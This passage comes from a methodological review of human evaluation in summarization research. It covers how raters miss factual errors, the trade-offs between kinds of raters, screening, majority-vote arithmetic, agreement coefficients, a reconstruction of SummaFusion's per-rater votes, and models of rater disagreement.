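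Sampling works less well for summaries with few errors. If a summary has one wrong unit, a rater who sees half of the units will miss it half the time. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged this but thought it mattered little because the models of the time made so many mistakes. The problem has become more serious as models have improved.

Highlighting source sentences that seemed relevant to each unit of a summary did not help raters much. When researchers inserted errors into some units of human-written summaries, raters caught them about equally well with highlights (92% accuracy) and without (93%). Highlights sped up the first few units, but over the whole task raters took 48 seconds per unit with them and 41 without. Nearly all the raters who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole source anyway, and most searched it for keywords.

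Lee and colleagues gave raters more help, highlighting similar sentences and also showing a language model's verdict on each summary sentence, with its reasons. Alpha for checking facts averaged 0.60 over nine kinds of text, ranging from 0.63 to 0.78 for short texts and from 0.42 to 0.65 for long ones. On meeting transcripts, workers from Mechanical Turk reached 0.65, while language experts in another study had reached 0.40. This comparison may overstate the workers' reliability, because people who see the same machine verdict can agree by following it. Lee and colleagues tried to detect this by mixing in tasks with known answers.

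Checking a claim is harder than checking whether a summary includes a key fact, because the rater has to search the source instead of the summary. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), agreement between raters (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.63 for checking claims against the source and 0.86 for matching key facts to summary sentences.

### Do overall preferences reflect factual errors?

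A separate check for factual errors would be unnecessary if raters took full account of them when choosing a summary. Hosking and colleagues tested whether they do, using 900 texts written by four language models and by people. One group of raters from Prolific scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A different group marked whether it contained each of ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, so only part of the evidence concerns summaries.

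The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to do the task lowered it the most, while false claims and inconsistency with the input lowered it much less. Falcon 40B had the highest average score of any system (3.79), although raters found inconsistencies in 8.1% of its texts. MPT 30B scored 3.76, with inconsistencies in only 3.1%.

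This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that raters penalized summaries with many made-up facts but gave little credit for having none. The raters who gave the overall scores did not have to look for errors, so they may have missed them rather than noticed them and not minded.

A second experiment supports that explanation. Hosking and colleagues had models write some texts in a cautious tone and others in an assertive one, then checked a sample of 300 texts themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table shows the share of texts marked as inconsistent with the input.

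| Tone | Marked by raters | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Normal | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.6% | 19.3% |

Raters found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, although these had the most errors according to the researchers' own labels. Assertive texts also tended to get higher overall scores (a correlation of 0.68), though raters may have perceived good texts as more assertive. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their labels are not a neutral standard, but the gaps between their labels and the raters' are large.

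### Separate questions and trained raters

Asking raters about consistency separately focuses their attention, but they still miss many errors. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the group that had marked errors, and these scores tracked almost every kind of error more closely than the other group's did. But the figures in the table above come from a separate question about consistency, and raters missed about two-thirds of the inconsistencies in the texts with a normal tone.

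Raters also let one fault affect their judgment of another. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these texts as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request, but they also reported more false claims and self-contradictions, which don't depend on the request. The researchers suggest that precise instructions, examples and a trained group of raters would reduce the problem.

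*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of raters affects judgments of consistency. The researchers collected 96 GPT and Claude summaries of short stories from Reddit. Mechanical Turk workers judged 97% of the summaries consistent, Upwork freelancers 64%, and the researchers themselves 45%.

Better raters still missed errors. Three Upwork freelancers judged every sentence and explained each error they marked. They agreed very closely (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85) and found 35 inconsistent summaries. The total rose to 60 when the researchers added errors they had found themselves and the genuine ones among those that other freelancers had found with the help of GPT-4's suggestions. The first three freelancers had agreed so closely partly because they overlooked the same errors.

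Most of these errors are obvious once someone points them out. In one summary, a character trades a gold coin for 15 silver ones instead of three. In another, a man insults the heroine, when in the story his husband does. The researchers missed errors too. All three agreed on only 46% of the summaries before discussing their verdicts, and even afterwards they passed 11 that the freelancers had marked as inconsistent. GPT-4's suggestions uncovered errors that nobody else had found, but also led freelancers to accept some that were not real.

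Newer models made errors that were harder to spot. The Upwork freelancers found 15 inconsistent summaries from the three older models, and all three freelancers caught the error in 9 of them. They found 20 from the three newer models, and all three caught the error in 5.

Raters may miss errors partly because they judge a summary by its general impression. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied four collections in which each summary was labelled consistent or not. They had five language models judge whether each sentence was supported, then tested whether the labels followed the share of supported sentences or a strict rule that fails a summary for any unsupported sentence. A summary with one wrong sentence out of three fails the strict rule but is still 67% supported. On two collections, the labels correlated more closely with the share for all five models. On the other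 two, they did so for three of the five.

The researchers also looked at summaries that had passed even though all five models flagged the same sentence. A person checked 78 such sentences and found that 61 were unsupported. The share of passed summaries containing such a sentence was 2% in one set of CNN/DailyMail articles and 40% in a mixed collection. Many of the errors in a third collection were leftover website text, which reveals little about how people read.

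Overall judgments sometimes reflect factual consistency. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had raters score summaries from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, and also rank them by overall quality. Human-written summaries scored higher than those of all five models on informativeness and faithfulness, but lower than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence. The human-written summaries still won 66% to 90% of the overall comparisons, depending on the model. Scoring the four qualities may have drawn raters' attention to content, as marking errors did in the study by Hosking and colleagues.

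Researchers can also limit the influence of style by choosing pairs of summaries with similar wording. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2025), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, point out that raters' overall preferences often neglect factual errors even when the instructions mention them. To train models, the researchers paired summaries with nearly identical wording and used automatic scores to pick the more accurate one. Human raters could judge such pairs too, since they would have little besides accuracy to compare when two summaries differ only in a name or a date. But most pairs from competing systems are less similar and still need a separate check for factual consistency.

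That check is practical for a study the size of SummaFusion's. Krishna and colleagues estimate that an XSum summary contains two or three units, so a rater would judge about 250 units for fifty articles with two summaries each. At 41 seconds per unit, this would take just under three hours. It would probably take less, because the 41-second figure comes from stories of about 5,000 words, while XSum articles have about 400.

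## How many raters, and who they are

The SummaFusion study had three raters for each dataset, all volunteer graduate students. Small panels and student raters are common in summarization research, but many researchers publish too little about their raters for anyone to know how common.

### What researchers report

The 95 studies that Steen and Markert surveyed came from 58 papers that each introduced a new summarization system. Researchers most often collected two or three judgments per summary (30 studies), followed by four or five (27). They did not report the number for another 28 studies.

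Studies with the same number of judgments per summary can have very different numbers of raters. If a study has 100 summaries with three judgments each, three people may have judged all 100, or 300 people may have judged one each. One person with unusual taste would supply a third of the data in the first case but only one judgment in 300 in the second. Yet 58 of the 95 studies did not report the total number of raters. Of the 37 that did, 25 had five raters or fewer. Steen and Markert could work out the full design of only 26 studies, including just 6 of the 49 that hired crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online.

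Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries, published between 2018 and 2022, and found that only 44 used human raters. The raters were graduate students or other researchers in 13 of these, and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk in 9. Another 11 papers contained no details about the raters, and 5 described them only as native speakers of English. Of the 44 studies, 33 had several raters per summary, but researchers reported how well the raters agreed in only 12.

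In a third survey, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues examined 55 summarization papers from three large conferences in 2022. Of the 39 that included human evaluation, 35 gave the number of raters, 24 described the raters, 12 reported agreement and 4 released the judgments. None included a power analysis, and Mei and colleagues also found none in papers from 2024 and 2025. Reporting of the number of raters seems to have improved a lot since Steen and Markert's survey, but the two teams may have counted differently, since a phrase such as "three raters per summary" gives the number per summary but not the total.

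### Five kinds of rater

Researchers mostly choose among five kinds of people. The pay in the table comes from published studies, and the other entries are rough judgments.

| Raters | Cost | Skill at the task | Independence from the researchers | Resemblance to ordinary readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | Usually free | High | Low | Low |
| Graduate students | Free or cheap | Fairly high | Depends on the laboratory | Low, except for research papers |
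| Freelance proofreaders and editors | $15 to $20 an hour | High, after a test | High | Low |
| Crowd workers | About $12 an hour | Varies widely | High | Moderate |
| Trained in-house staff | Salaries and training time | High | Moderate | Low |

Colleagues know how summarization systems tend to fail, which helps them find errors. They may also recognise a system's style or know which result the researchers want. Graduate students from another department would mostly avoid this problem. A language requirement, such as the TOEFL score in the SummaReranker study, ensures that students understand the articles but not that they will check details such as dates.

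In-house staff can practise for months, as the six Google raters in Gooding and colleagues' study of two screens had. But they work for the company whose tools or systems they judge, which may make them too generous.

Hiring crowd workers instead of freelancers may save little money in a small study. If a rater needs three minutes to read a short article, compare two one-sentence summaries and tick a reason, three raters need a total of seven and a half hours for fifty documents. That costs $90 at the $12 an hour that Fabbri and colleagues aimed to pay crowd workers, and $112 to $150 at the rates Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers, before any platform fees. The bigger saving is in the researchers' time, because a crowd platform can supply dozens of people without interviews.

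### Crowd workers and experts

Researchers have long doubted whether crowd workers can judge summaries. Fabbri and colleagues cite *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (Gillick and Liu, 2010), which showed that non-experts' judgments can differ greatly from experts' and that non-experts may agree less with one another than experts do. Fabbri and colleagues therefore had five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts score the same summaries on the same four qualities. Two of the experts had written academic papers on summarization, and the third had written an undergraduate thesis on it.

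The correlation between the two groups' average scores for each summary was close to 0. This may be partly because most of the summaries were good. The experts' average score for consistency was above 4.6 for 14 of the 17 systems and variants in the results, which leaves little variation for the workers' scores to match. But the two groups also noticed different things in individual summaries. The table gives average scores for three summaries of the article about the Buckingham Palace guard.

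| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowd | Fluency, experts | Fluency, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and accurate | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Incident "caught on a manhole cover" | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Accurate, but with "camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The workers scored the summary with the false claim higher for consistency than the accurate one with the repeated word. They also scored it 4.0 for relevance, slightly above the flawless summary's 3.8. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that workers formed a general impression of each summary and based all four scores on it.

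In their first round, the experts agreed with one another less than the crowd workers did, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 against 0.49, even though the crowd's scores hardly distinguished a false claim from a repeated word. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round, in which they could see one another's scores and reconsidered those that were far from the others'. Fabbri and colleagues urged them to stay critical, but acknowledge that the procedure could pull scores towards the average. The 0.71 therefore measures agreement after consultation, and only the first-round figure can be fairly compared with the crowd's.

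Krishna and colleagues tested raters on questions with known answers. They took human-written summaries of science fiction stories, altered half of the highlighted clauses by swapping a name or adding a negation, and asked raters whether the story supported each clause. Mechanical Turk workers were right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.15. Freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Planted errors are probably easier to spot than a model's own, so crowd workers might do even worse on real summaries.

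Crowd workers can do well if the task is simple enough. Mechanical Turk workers from the same pool agreed closely when they matched small facts for Liu, Fabbri and colleagues but only weakly when they rated whole summaries, so most of the difference must come from the question. The researchers spent about 150 hours simplifying the task because they wrote all the facts themselves, at two to five minutes per summary.

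### Taste and errors

One reply to these findings is that experts are the wrong standard for some questions. A rater can be wrong about whether the Harfield bridge reopens in September or December, but whether a driver prefers a ten-word summary or a 28-word one is a matter of taste. If most drivers prefer the longer summary and a summarization researcher prefers the shorter one, a newspaper needs to know the drivers' preference.

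Even after their second round, the experts in Fabbri and colleagues' study disagreed most about relevance and coherence, so expertise did not settle these questions. Steen and Markert used crowd workers instead of experts, paying them at least £7.50 an hour, and the workers' judgments of coherence and repetition produced stable system averages. For those two qualities, a reader's impression is more or less what a study needs to measure.

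Crowd workers don't perfectly represent ordinary readers, however. Fabbri and colleagues accepted only workers with at least 10,000 approved tasks, and people with that much practice read differently from people who want the news. An ordinary reader's preference can also rest on a mistake. A driver might choose Summary A because it gives the closure dates, then take an unnecessary detour until December because those dates are wrong. It would make sense to have freelancers or experts check the facts, and to tell readers about any errors before they choose between the summaries.

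### Screening raters

Researchers who hire strangers usually filter them before the work begins and watch them while it goes on.

The easiest filter to apply is the approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. Fabbri and colleagues required 97%, and Liu, Fabbri and colleagues 98%. It is a weak filter because clients often accept careless work without checking it. The Mechanical Turk workers who scored 62% on Krishna and colleagues' test had approval rates above 90% and Amazon's "Master" qualification.

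A qualification test measures the skill directly. Krishna and colleagues gave nine freelancers their test of altered clauses, paid all nine for it, and hired the six who got at least 85% right. For the biomedical articles they kept only three of the six, all with experience reading such work.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues selected raters much more strictly for their 2026 comparison of human-written and machine-written summaries. They recruited on Prolific, where candidates needed an approval rate of at least 85%, an undergraduate education and high proficiency in the relevant language. Five experts with doctorates, one for each dataset, first scored six summaries of each of 20 sources. Candidates then scored the same summaries, and passed if their scores correlated with the expert's at 0.65 or more on each of the study's four qualities. Of the 787 candidates, 167 (21%) passed.

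Raters who pass a test may still become careless after hours of work, so researchers mix in attention checks, which are items with an obvious right answer, such as a pair in which one summary is of a different article. These checks catch raters who aren't reading, but not those who read quickly and miss a small error such as a wrong month. Researchers can also repeat items to see whether a rater gives the same answer twice, as Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues did with 5% of theirs.

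Recalibration means reminding raters of the instructions when their standards drift apart. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues calculated alpha after every 20 items and sent reminders whenever it fell below 0.70. They excluded anyone whose correlation with the other raters fell below 0.60. The final alphas ranged from 0.70 to 0.84, depending on the dataset and the quality being rated.

These are high figures for scores of whole summaries, but they are high partly because of how the raters were selected. The researchers admitted only people whose scores were close to one expert's, removed those who later disagreed with the rest, and then measured agreement among those who remained. This expert, a specialist in EU law, set the standard for summaries in 24 languages and could use translation tools, so a native speaker could have been rejected for noticing something that a translation hid.

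The raters in this study mostly preferred the human-written summaries, which is good evidence about readers who judge as specialists do. But the screening test might have excluded people who consistently preferred smooth summaries to informative ones. If many ordinary readers share that preference, they could prefer the machine-written summaries.

### What a majority vote buys

After choosing the kind of rater, researchers have to decide how many to hire. Suppose one of two summaries is better and each rater independently picks it with probability 0.6. The majority of a three-rater panel is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so the panel picks the better summary about 65% of the time (0.648).

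| Chance that one rater is right | 3 raters | 5 raters | 9 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 27% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 73% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |

Going from three raters to five costs two-thirds more and raises the chance of a right verdict on a document from 65% to 68%. It would take about forty raters to reach 90%. Better raters help much more than extra ones, since three people who are each right 80% of the time do better than nine who are right 60% of the time. By the same calculation, it would take a majority of about 27 Mechanical Turk workers, each right 62% of the time, to match one of Krishna and colleagues' freelancers. (Extra raters have another benefit, because the size of the panel affects a study's chance of detecting a real difference between systems.)

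A majority vote is less accurate than a single rater when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right, as can happen with well-hidden factual errors. If each rater notices a particular error 40% of the time, a majority of three will notice it only 35% of the time. A better rule for factual consistency is to have someone check any error that even one rater reports.

The arithmetic also applies to differences in taste. If 60% of readers would prefer Summary A, a panel of three will choose Summary B about 35% of the time. This affects how researchers should report win rates. If 60% of readers prefer system A's summary of each document, system A will receive about 60% of the individual votes, whatever the size of the panel. But if researchers count one majority verdict per document, it will win about 65% of documents with three raters and 73% with nine. A system's lead can therefore look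 larger in one study than in another only because the panel was bigger.

Raters differ in ways that the calculation doesn't account for. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), six highly educated raters scored summaries of 20 news articles from 1 to 5 for relevance. The table shows each rater's average score for the best three of the five models.

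| Rater | Phi3-Mini | Llama3.2-3B-Ins | Qwen2-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.45 | 4.65 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 4.60 | 4.45 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 4.35 | 3.28 |
| 4 | 3.45 | 3.65 | 2.70 |
| 5 | 4.60 | 4.00 | 3.60 |
| 6 | 4.25 | 4.10 | 3.25 |
| Average | 4.23 | 4.20 | 3.17 |

All six raters put Qwen2-0.5B third and agreed on the order of the two models below it, so any one of them would have been enough to rank those three. They split three to three between Phi3-Mini and Llama3.2-3B-Ins for first place. The individual scores give Phi3-Mini a tiny lead, but the averages Xu and colleagues print put Llama3.2-3B-Ins ahead. Of the 20 possible panels of three raters, 12 would put Phi3-Mini first by average score and 8 would put Llama3.2-3B-Ins first, so a study with three of these raters could easily have picked either model.

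### When raters share a bias

The majority-vote figures assume that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that every rater picks the longer summary, and that the longer one is better 60% of the time. Each rater is still right 60% of the time, but they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority vote is also right 60% of the time, whether the panel has three raters or 300.

A milder bias still limits what a larger panel can achieve. Suppose that raters all pick the longer summary on half of the documents and judge independently on the other half, and that each rater is right 60% of the time on both halves. Three raters will then reach the right verdict about 62% of the time, compared with 65% if they always judged independently. Even a very large panel could not do better than 80%, because at best it would be right on all of the second half and 60% of the first.

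Raters do seem to share such habits. In the study by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, the systems with longer summaries got higher average scores whether or not raters had read the article, and Hosking and colleagues' raters overlooked more errors in assertive texts. Krishna and colleagues' test gives more direct evidence. Two independent raters who are each right 62% of the time will give the same answer about 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²), which is a kappa of about 0.06 if they call half of the clauses supported. The crowd workers' kappa was higher, at 0.15. The freelancers' kappa was 0.71, compared with about 0.64 if their mistakes had been independent. Raters in both groups apparently tended to go wrong on the same clauses, perhaps because some were hard for everyone, although the gaps are small enough that chance could explain them.

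Adding more raters of the same kind does little to reduce a bias they share. Researchers can do more by removing its cause, for example by making both summaries the same length, or by recruiting raters whose habits are likely to differ. Three graduate students from one laboratory who have read many of the same machine-written summaries are more likely to share a blind spot than a student, a proofreader and a regular newspaper reader.

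## How much small panels disagree

Raters who share a bias can agree closely and still be wrong. When agreement is low, three other raters might well have voted differently on many of the same documents, so readers need to know how much of a system's lead comes from the choice of raters.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of documents on which two raters give the same answer. Some of it is luck, since two people who toss coins to choose between summaries will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

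κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the raw agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which Meg and Owen each label ten items 0 or 1. Meg uses 1 twice, Owen uses it four times, and they agree on six items. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.56, so their 60% agreement is barely above chance, and kappa is only (0.60 − 0.56) / 0.44, or 0.09.

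Kappa compares two raters who have both judged every document. For a panel of three, researchers can average the kappas of the three pairs, or use Fleiss' version. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters directly, and starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *Dₒ* / *Dₑ*

*Dₒ* is the observed disagreement, and *Dₑ* is the disagreement expected if the panel's answers were assigned at random. Meg and Owen disagree on 40% of items. Their twenty answers are fourteen 0s and six 1s, and two answers drawn at random from that pool differ 44.2% of the time (2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19)). Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.400 / 0.442, or 0.095.

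Alpha can still be calculated when answers are missing, because it compares pairs of answers within each document. A document with three answers gives three pairs, a document with two gives one, and a document with a single answer is excluded. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four people label twelve items but leave out 7 of the 48 answers, and alpha is 0.743.

Alpha can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. If a study codes its answers as 1 for system A, 2 for a tie and 3 for system B, and squares the differences, then a disagreement between A and B counts four times as much as one between A and a tie. In Krippendorff's example, alpha rises from 0.743 to 0.849 when the labels are treated as numbers this way, so a paper should say which version it used.

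Both coefficients can be low when nearly every answer is the same, as with the grammar ratings in *SEAHORSE*. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), a study of how AI systems use what they know about a person's preferences, one rater accepted all 200 pairs of test cases and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was 0 because chance agreement was also 99.5%. The raters rejected too few pairs for us to tell whether they would have rejected the same ones.

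### Recovering SummaFusion's raters

Ravaut and colleagues reported neither coefficient. Their standard deviations cannot replace one, because two raters with the same totals may have disagreed on every document.

However, the published figures show each rater's totals. The calculation below is our own, not the paper's, and uses the XSum comparison with PEGASUS.

1. Multiply the average by three to get the total. PEGASUS received 46 votes, SummaFusion 73, and there were 31 ties.
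2. Recover the sum of the squared counts, which is 2 × SD² + total² / 3. For PEGASUS that is 2 × 6.11² + 46² / 3, or 780. For SummaFusion it is 1,891, and for ties it is 451.
3. Find three whole numbers with that total and that sum of squares. Only 10, 14 and 22 fit PEGASUS, and only 19, 21 and 33 fit SummaFusion. Two sets fit the ties: 3, 9 and 19, or 1, 15 and 15.
4. Match the counts so that each rater has fifty answers. A rater with 15 ties has 35 preferences, and the only counts that make 35 are 14 and 21. Two raters cannot both have them, which rules out 1, 15 and 15. The remaining set fits in just one way.

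The same method gives a single solution for each of the other five comparisons. Each cell below shows one rater's votes for the rival, votes for SummaFusion, and ties. Each row orders the raters by how often they called a tie, so a column may show different raters in different rows.

| Dataset | Rival | Fewest ties | Middle | Most ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | PEGASUS | 14, 33, 3 | 22, 19, 9 | 10, 21, 19 |
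| XSum | SummaReranker | 24, 20, 6 | 19, 21, 10 | 18, 20, 12 |
| Reddit TIFU | PEGASUS | 11, 35, 4 | 10, 28, 12 | 8, 29, 13 |
| Reddit TIFU | SummaReranker | 14, 32, 4 | 11, 34, 5 | 13, 31, 6 |
| SAMSum | PEGASUS | 13, 31, 6 | 15, 24, 11 | 16, 23, 11 |
| SAMSum | SummaReranker | 17, 26, 7 | 18, 24, 8 | 16, 23, 11 |

On Reddit TIFU and SAMSum, every rater preferred SummaFusion to both rivals. On XSum, one rater chose PEGASUS slightly more often than SummaFusion, 22 times to 19. SummaFusion's overall lead of 27 votes came mostly from one rater who chose it 33 times. Without that rater, it would have led by 40 to 32. According to the paper, people "clearly prefer" SummaFusion on XSum, but only two of the three raters did.

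In the 61 to 61 draw with SummaReranker on XSum, by contrast, no rater favoured either system by more than four documents, so the tie does not come from two raters with strong opposite preferences cancelling each other out.

The totals in the table also limit how well the raters can have agreed. Take the two raters with 3 and 9 ties in the comparison with PEGASUS. Their chance agreement is

(14 × 22 + 33 × 19 + 3 × 9) / 50² = 38.5%

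The two raters could have given the same answer on at most 14 + 19 + 3 = 36 of the 50 documents, or 72%. Chance agreement is 0.385, so kappa is at most (0.72 − 0.385) / (1 − 0.385), or about 0.54. If they had agreed on half of the documents, kappa would be 0.19. By the same reasoning, alpha for all three raters is at most about 0.56.

We can learn even less about agreement from similar totals. In the XSum comparison with SummaReranker, the raters with 10 and 12 ties have nearly identical counts, but they could have agreed on as many as 48 of the 50 articles or on none.

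### Agreement in larger studies

The best-documented figures come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the OpenAI study of Reddit summaries. The raters were freelancers and staff of labelling services. OpenAI's researchers trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and dismissed the weakest. The agreement percentages exclude comparisons where any rater had no preference, so a rater who guessed would agree with another rater 50% of the time on average.

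| Who judged | Which summaries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | Training data | 72% |
| A rater and a researcher | Two by one early model | 77% |
| Two researchers | Two by one early model | 73% |
| Two researchers | Hardest pairs | about 65% |
| Two researchers | Easiest pairs | about 80% |
| Two researchers | Pairs they had discussed | about 95% |

The hardest pairs contained two summaries by the same trained model, and the easiest contained a weaker model's summary and the reference. If chance agreement is 50%, then 72% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44, 65% to 0.30 and 80% to 0.60. Agreement therefore depends heavily on which systems the panel compares.

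OpenAI's researchers also took the majority vote of three raters, which matched a researcher's choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. Gooding and colleagues later described this as a rise in agreement among the raters, but it measures how often the majority vote agrees with the researcher.

Raters of much longer texts agree about as often. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound for any model that learns from these labels. That bound seems too low, because the majority vote of OpenAI's raters matched the researchers more often than a single rater did. A model that learned what most experts prefer could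 likewise agree with one expert more often than another expert would.

The lowest figure comes from Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*. They paid freelance writers to summarize 100 news articles, half from CNN/DailyMail and half from XSum, and compared the results with summaries by Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The summaries were similar in length, averaging 53.2 words for the writers and 52.0 for the model. The model copied an average of 12.1 words at a time from the articles, while the writers rephrased more and copied only 2.1.

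Six raters compared all 100 pairs without knowing who had written which summary, and could call the two equally good. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.32 on which summary contained more facts, but on which they preferred overall it was 0.07, close to what random answers would give. Yet the panel as a whole was evenly split on both questions.

Zhang and colleagues infer that the model's summaries were close in quality to the writers', and that the choice between them depended on each rater's taste in style. One rater, who had also written some of the summaries, rephrased heavily when writing but preferred the model's summaries, which copied more from the source text, 57% of the time.

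The inference is reasonable, but an alpha of 0.07 cannot establish it alone. Raters with strong and opposite tastes would produce that figure, and so would raters who found the summaries equally good and chose almost at random. The 57% doesn't settle the matter, since a person tossing a coin would get at least 57 out of 100 about one time in ten. Screening may also have contributed to the gap between the questions. Zhang and colleagues had rejected candidates whose answers to test questions about informativeness differed too much from their own, which could have raised agreement on facts without affecting agreement on preference.

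Agreement scores are more informative than the adjectives used to describe them. Zhang and colleagues call their 0.32 moderate agreement, the paper on research reports uses the same word for 0.43, and *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) uses it for 0.70. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, warn that values are even harder to interpret when the coefficient weights some disagreements more than others, although they think such coefficients suit many tasks better.

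### Why raters disagree

The survey *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task or the raters, and notes that these sources interact. Four causes matter most in a summary study, and each leaves different evidence.

| Cause | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | Raters fail attention checks or contradict their own earlier answers |
| An unclear question | Agreement rises after researchers rewrite the instructions |
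| Summaries of nearly equal quality | Disagreements cluster on certain pairs, and raters hesitate over them |
| Different tastes | Each rater gives the same answer again later, but the raters lean in different directions |

Repeating some items is the simplest way to separate carelessness from taste. Researchers can also record how people read, as *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) did by tracking raters' mouse movements while they compared texts. Alpha was 0.25, and raters chose the same text as the original dataset's rater 59% of the time. The paper describes this level of agreement as normal for such a subjective task.

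There is good evidence that the question raters are asked affects how much they agree. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), raters who scored meeting summaries had an alpha of 0.84 for factuality and 0.68 for how well the summary fitted the reader's level of knowledge. In the 2025 study of opinion summaries, alpha rose from 0.70 in the first round to 0.86 in the second. The paper attributes part of the improvement to fuller guidelines that told raters how to decide what was important.

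Guidelines for raters can raise agreement by clearing up misunderstandings or by replacing the raters' judgment of what is important with the researchers'. Replacing their judgment is useful if the researchers know what readers need, but the results no longer show what the raters would have preferred.

Similar quality causes raters to disagree, as the gap between OpenAI's hardest and easiest pairs shows. Hesitation is a sign of this disagreement, and Gooding and colleagues found a statistically significant relationship between how often raters changed their top choice and how well they agreed.

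The gain from OpenAI's majority vote is a further clue to how disagreement is spread across pairs. By our own arithmetic, if on every pair 83% of people would choose the same summary, two raters would agree 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), and a majority of three would match another person 78% of the time. If instead everyone agreed on 44% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, two raters would still agree 72% of the time, but a majority vote would match another person no more often than a single rater does.

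The actual figure, 77%, is close to the first case, so most of the disagreements were probably over pairs in which one summary had an advantage that some raters missed or did not care about, not over pairs that nobody could tell apart. This is tentative because the 77% comes from a subset of the data. The researchers' 95% agreement after discussion suggests that many people had missed something, although one researcher may have deferred to the other.

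The role of taste is clearest when agreement varies with the subject. The experts who compared research reports had a kappa of 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.48 on science and technology, but 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) classified cases where people disagreed about a model's answers to users' requests. The reasons included the answer's layout, whether a refusal was appropriate, personal taste, and which kind of user the answer suited. People can disagree about summaries for several of the same reasons, such as whether a summary should be written for an expert or a beginner.

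### Low agreement as information

Some researchers argue that low agreement is not a flaw. Cachola and colleagues chose not to measure agreement among their 20 volunteers and relied on careful recruitment to ensure quality. They write that high agreement would even suggest that the study had failed to capture what each person needed.

The volunteers still clearly preferred summaries by DeepSeek-V3.1 to those by Llama-3.3-70B, choosing them in 73% of the first-round comparisons between the two models. But only the person who asked a question judged the answers to it, so it is unclear whether an unusual choice reflects an unusual need or a careless reading. Having each volunteer repeat a few comparisons would have helped distinguish the two.

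Disagreement can also be useful in training. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 paper on summarization, argues that maximizing agreement selects easy comparisons, from which a model learns only superficial lessons. OpenAI's experience supports this. Its researchers found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with them did not help, and that even low-confidence choices were worth keeping.

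Those arguments work best when a study has many raters. Suppose we take the XSum comparison at face value, and one rater in three leans towards PEGASUS. The 95% confidence interval for the share of readers who would lean the same way runs from about 1% to 91%. With only three raters, we can see that readers' tastes may vary, but not whether PEGASUS's supporters are a small minority or most of the public. If the same raters judged more documents, we would know each rater's leaning more precisely, but this interval would be just as wide.

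Even when raters show low agreement on single documents, their averages for whole systems can be stable, as Steen and Markert found with sixty raters. It therefore matters whether a paper relies on judgments of single documents or on system averages.

### Models of disagreement

Recent methods keep the disagreement in the analysis instead of voting it away. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, assume that each item has a true quality level that nobody observes. For each rater, the method estimates how likely that person is to give each answer at each true level, which separates strict raters from lenient ones. It then combines the raters' answers into a probability for each level:

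P(level *c* | answers) ∝ *μ_c* × Π *π_r*(answer of rater *r* | *c*)

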